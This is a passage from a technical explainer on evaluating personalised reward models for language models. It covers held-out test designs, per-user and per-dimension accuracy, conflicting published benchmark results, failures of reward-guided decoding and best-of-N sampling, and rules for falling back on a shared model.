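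Language models cost less than human judges, but they can favour personalisation that users don't want. In the same study, participants with clear preferences chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time and a pretrained reward model 81.1%, although both models had access to the person's memories.

### A test plan

1. Split the data in two ways. Hold out some comparisons from each training user to test how well the model has learned people it knows. Hold out other users entirely, adapt to each one with a few comparisons and test on the rest. Keep each conversation on one side of the split.
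2. Train a pooled model and a separate model per user on the same features and data. Where possible, add a language model that simply has the user's past choices in its prompt.
3. Adapt the model to each test user with somebody else's comparisons. If accuracy doesn't fall, the gain didn't come from personalisation.
4. Report the worst-served tenth of users as well as the average. Pick them using half of the test comparisons and measure their accuracy on the other half, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't count against the model.
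5. Report accuracy separately for each dimension, starting with the least covered.
6. Plot accuracy against the number of comparisons per user, from zero upwards, for all the models. The point where the personalised curve overtakes the pooled one is the minimum worth collecting. Once the separate models catch up, other people's data no longer help.
7. Ask some users for fresh judgements of the responses that the finished system produces.

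Small tests can't support claims about individuals. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of one person's pairs and one model is 5 percentage points more accurate. That difference reaches two standard errors only at about 320 comparisons, and few people supply that many.

### A better average with a rare preference at chance

Suppose 100 test users have each made 100 comparisons for training and 100 for testing. Each set has Ana's mix of 60 on detail, 38 on formality and 2 on humour. The users' weights match hers in size but vary in sign. Three quarters of users like detail, three quarters like formality, and half like humour while the other half dislike it. The developer's personalised model has two shared reward functions, one for detail and one for formality, because humour comparisons were too rare to produce a third.

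| Feature | Test comparisons | Pooled model | Personalised model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 6,000 | 59.5% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Formality | 3,800 | 57.3% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 200 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 58.5% | 66.6% | 66.8% |

Personalisation raises average accuracy by 8 points, but the model has learned nothing about any user's taste in humour. The separate models do better on humour even with two training comparisons per user, but this adds only 0.2 points to the average, which has a standard error of about 0.5. In the humour row, their advantage is nearly 11 points, or about three standard errors. The developer can find the problem with the existing data by reporting humour in a separate row and including the per-user baseline.

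### Why the published results conflict

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods and found that personalisation helped most when users disagreed strongly. The best method, which combines a learned vector for each user with a shared model, was up to 6% more accurate than separate models. The methods differed by up to 36%. Rezk and colleagues tested different methods and found that a pooled model often matched or beat the personalised ones. The table shows how the tests differed. Where known, the share of pairs on which at least one user disagreed with the others is in the second column.

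| Test | Disagreement | Comparisons per user | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS | 100% | Thousands | Simulated | Personalised models well ahead |
| Dong and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 87% | Thousands | Simulated | Personalised models ahead |
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | 49% | Thousands | Real | Little difference |
| Rezk and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Two styles | 100 | Real | Four of six personalised methods ahead |
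| Rezk and colleagues, PRISM | Unknown | 14.5 on average | Real | Pooled model ahead |
| Rezk and colleagues, Pref-LaMP | Unknown | 49 on average | Real | Pooled model ahead or level |

How much people disagree limits how much personalisation can improve accuracy. For the five Reddit annotators in Dong and colleagues' test, the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81–87% of the time. If people are at most 90% consistent, a personalised model could improve on the majority's choice by only 3 to 9 points. Rezk and colleagues used more annotators, whose preferences they describe as a simple choice between two styles. In their test, the pooled model scored 73.7%, while the best personalised methods, PAL and LoRe, scored 87.0% and 82.6%.

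On PRISM, each new user had few comparisons, and the personalised methods scored between 52.8% and 74.3%, against 77.9% for the pooled model. That test used one comparison from each of 139 users, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points. On all the test comparisons, the pooled model still led, with 64.5% against 62.7% for the best personalised method.

Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its published PRISM results because of a problem in preparing the data, which casts further doubt on LoRe's reported ten-point gain on PRISM. However, Rezk and colleagues trained LoRe without the pretrained reward model that the original PRISM version builds on, and they changed PReF so that it could score single responses. Their results may therefore understate what the original methods can do.

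Kang attributes the conflict to user diversity, but these tests can't isolate that cause because the conflict was always strongest when the users were simulated and each had thousands of comparisons. A more informative experiment would use one dataset of real people and vary the number of comparisons per person while keeping the same people.

Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users on PersonalLLM with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. Group Preference Optimization, which trains a network to predict preferences from a few examples, came close to separate models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar known user barely beat the pooled model, possibly because there were only a handful of known users and none was a close match.

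### What newer benchmarks measure

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 test pairs built from real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from the answer. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators scored how well the responses met the criteria, giving the first kind an average of 4.8–4.9 out of 5 and the second 1.4–1.5. The best reward model picked the response that met the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best category.

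By default, the reward models received no information about the user, so an accuracy of 76% can't show that a model has learned individual users' preferences. Ma and colleagues suggest the models scored above chance because personal criteria overlap with general ideas of quality. The annotators also rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and this difference can help a general model identify the preferred response.

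Five reward models fine-tuned on personalised data scored 49–68%, mostly below the general models. This is weak evidence against personalisation, because each user appears with one question and no earlier comparisons, which left these models nothing to adapt to. Adding the user's raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the score without history, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

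Ma and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the responses that a reward model helps to produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but they come from only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

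*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined whether one public ranking of language models suits everybody. It ranked the models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings, which start equal and change after each vote.

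Much of this divergence could be noise. Even if everyone had identical preferences, the expected correlation would be only about 0.65 for a user with 59 votes, who would judge each model about six times, and about 0.5 for a user with 25 votes. These figures assume that the 20 models' strengths have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The 0.04 figure is especially doubtful because both averages come from the same votes. If those votes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should be near zero too. Each user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes, which is a reason to doubt Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths users towards the aggregate. Bradley–Terry estimates are fragile with so little data, since a model that has won or lost all its comparisons gets an infinite score. A good check would be to recompute the correlation with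 the same number of votes drawn at random from all users. Only the difference between the two correlations could be evidence of personal taste.

### Failures that accuracy hides

A reward model can rank recorded responses well and still guide a language model badly. Wen, Lou and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, call the resulting loss policy regret and note that its relation to accuracy remains unclear. Rezk and colleagues studied this with reward-guided decoding, in which the language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing the one with the highest

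log π(token) + λ · reward(token)

where λ sets the reward's influence. On Reddit TL;DR, one method with a small network per user had a reward accuracy of 77.8%. When Rezk and colleagues ranked the same kind of pairs by the combined score, accuracy fell to 53%, below the 62–65% of the language model without any reward.

They also built Pref-LaMP, in which the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between that title and the researcher's own. The table gives results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

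| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles with nearly identical scores, and putting the user's past choices in the prompt beat every reward model. With a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, however, this method was slightly worse than no personalisation, so it depends on a capable language model. The task is also a limited test of taste, because the rejected titles came from papers with similar abstracts and a model can often tell them from the preferred titles by topic. Rezk and colleagues chose λ partly by ROUGE-1, and the nearly identical scores may mean that the reward hardly influenced the text.

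Evaluating responses with the same reward model that helped produce them hides such failures. The pooled model scored its own titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but they gained only half a ROUGE point. GenARM, another shared model, had a 99.8% win rate even though its titles had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the unguided ones.

Best-of-N sampling can fail in a similar way. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports testing it with four general reward models on nine datasets. Output quality mostly stayed the same or fell as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64. Some of the models did improve explanations of product recommendations, but the best achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement. By contrast, *P-Check* (2026), which generates a checklist for each judgement, reports gains in both reward accuracy and personalised generation. A developer therefore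 has to test the reward model together with the method that will use it.

Personalisation can also damage abilities that the preference data don't test. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on individual users' preferences. After training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM, the model predicted users' preferences better, but its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by up to 20%. Training on Reddit TL;DR caused little change. Fine-tuning on any narrow dataset can make a model forget other skills, so a developer should run the same test on a pooled model trained on the same comparisons to see whether personalisation caused the loss.

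Confident scores for differences the data don't cover are harder to detect. If no recorded pair differs in humour, no held-out pair from the same source will either, so measuring accuracy on those pairs can't reveal the problem. The developer has to write new pairs, such as the same answer with and without a joke. If a user's taste in humour is unknown, predicted probabilities far from 50% on these pairs suggest that the model is overconfident, unless other users' data support them.

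Good overall calibration doesn't show that a model's confidence is reliable for personal preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, accuracy rose from 72.8% on all comparisons to 88.8% on the quarter of them where the model was most confident. For a version that used only the features concerning personal memories, it rose only from 62.5% to 64.2%. Confidence helped predict which responses people liked in general, but it barely helped predict whether they wanted the personal content.

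### When to fall back on the shared model

The developer should set the limits before seeing the test results, since choosing them afterwards makes it easy to excuse a failure.

| Finding | What to use |
|---|---|
| The user has fewer comparisons than the point where the personalised curve overtakes the pooled one | The shared model |
| Candidates differ mainly in a direction where the user's standard error exceeds any plausible weight | Shared weights in that direction, personal weights elsewhere |
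| No user's comparisons cover the direction | A plain default response, because the shared model has no evidence either |
| Somebody else's comparisons give the same gain | The shared model for everyone |
| Safety or reasoning falls below the preset limit | The shared model, or a separate safety check before personal ranking |
| Users don't prefer the personalised responses in a blind test | The shared model, even if reward accuracy improved |

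A gradual fallback is often better than a switch. The ridge penalty normally pulls a user's weights towards zero, but the developer can pull them towards the shared weights by using (λ/2)‖θ − θ_shared‖² instead. Ana's weights on detail and formality then mostly follow her own choices, and her humour weight stays close to the shared one until she has made more comparisons.

The shared model is a poor fallback for someone like Ben, whose tastes oppose the majority's. The developer can check for this by testing how well the shared model predicts each user's recorded choices. If the model is normally right 60% of the time, it will get 5 or fewer out of 20 right by chance for only about one or two users in 1,000. A user whose choices it predicts this badly should get a cautious personal model or a plain default response, and a few more questions if the service allows them.
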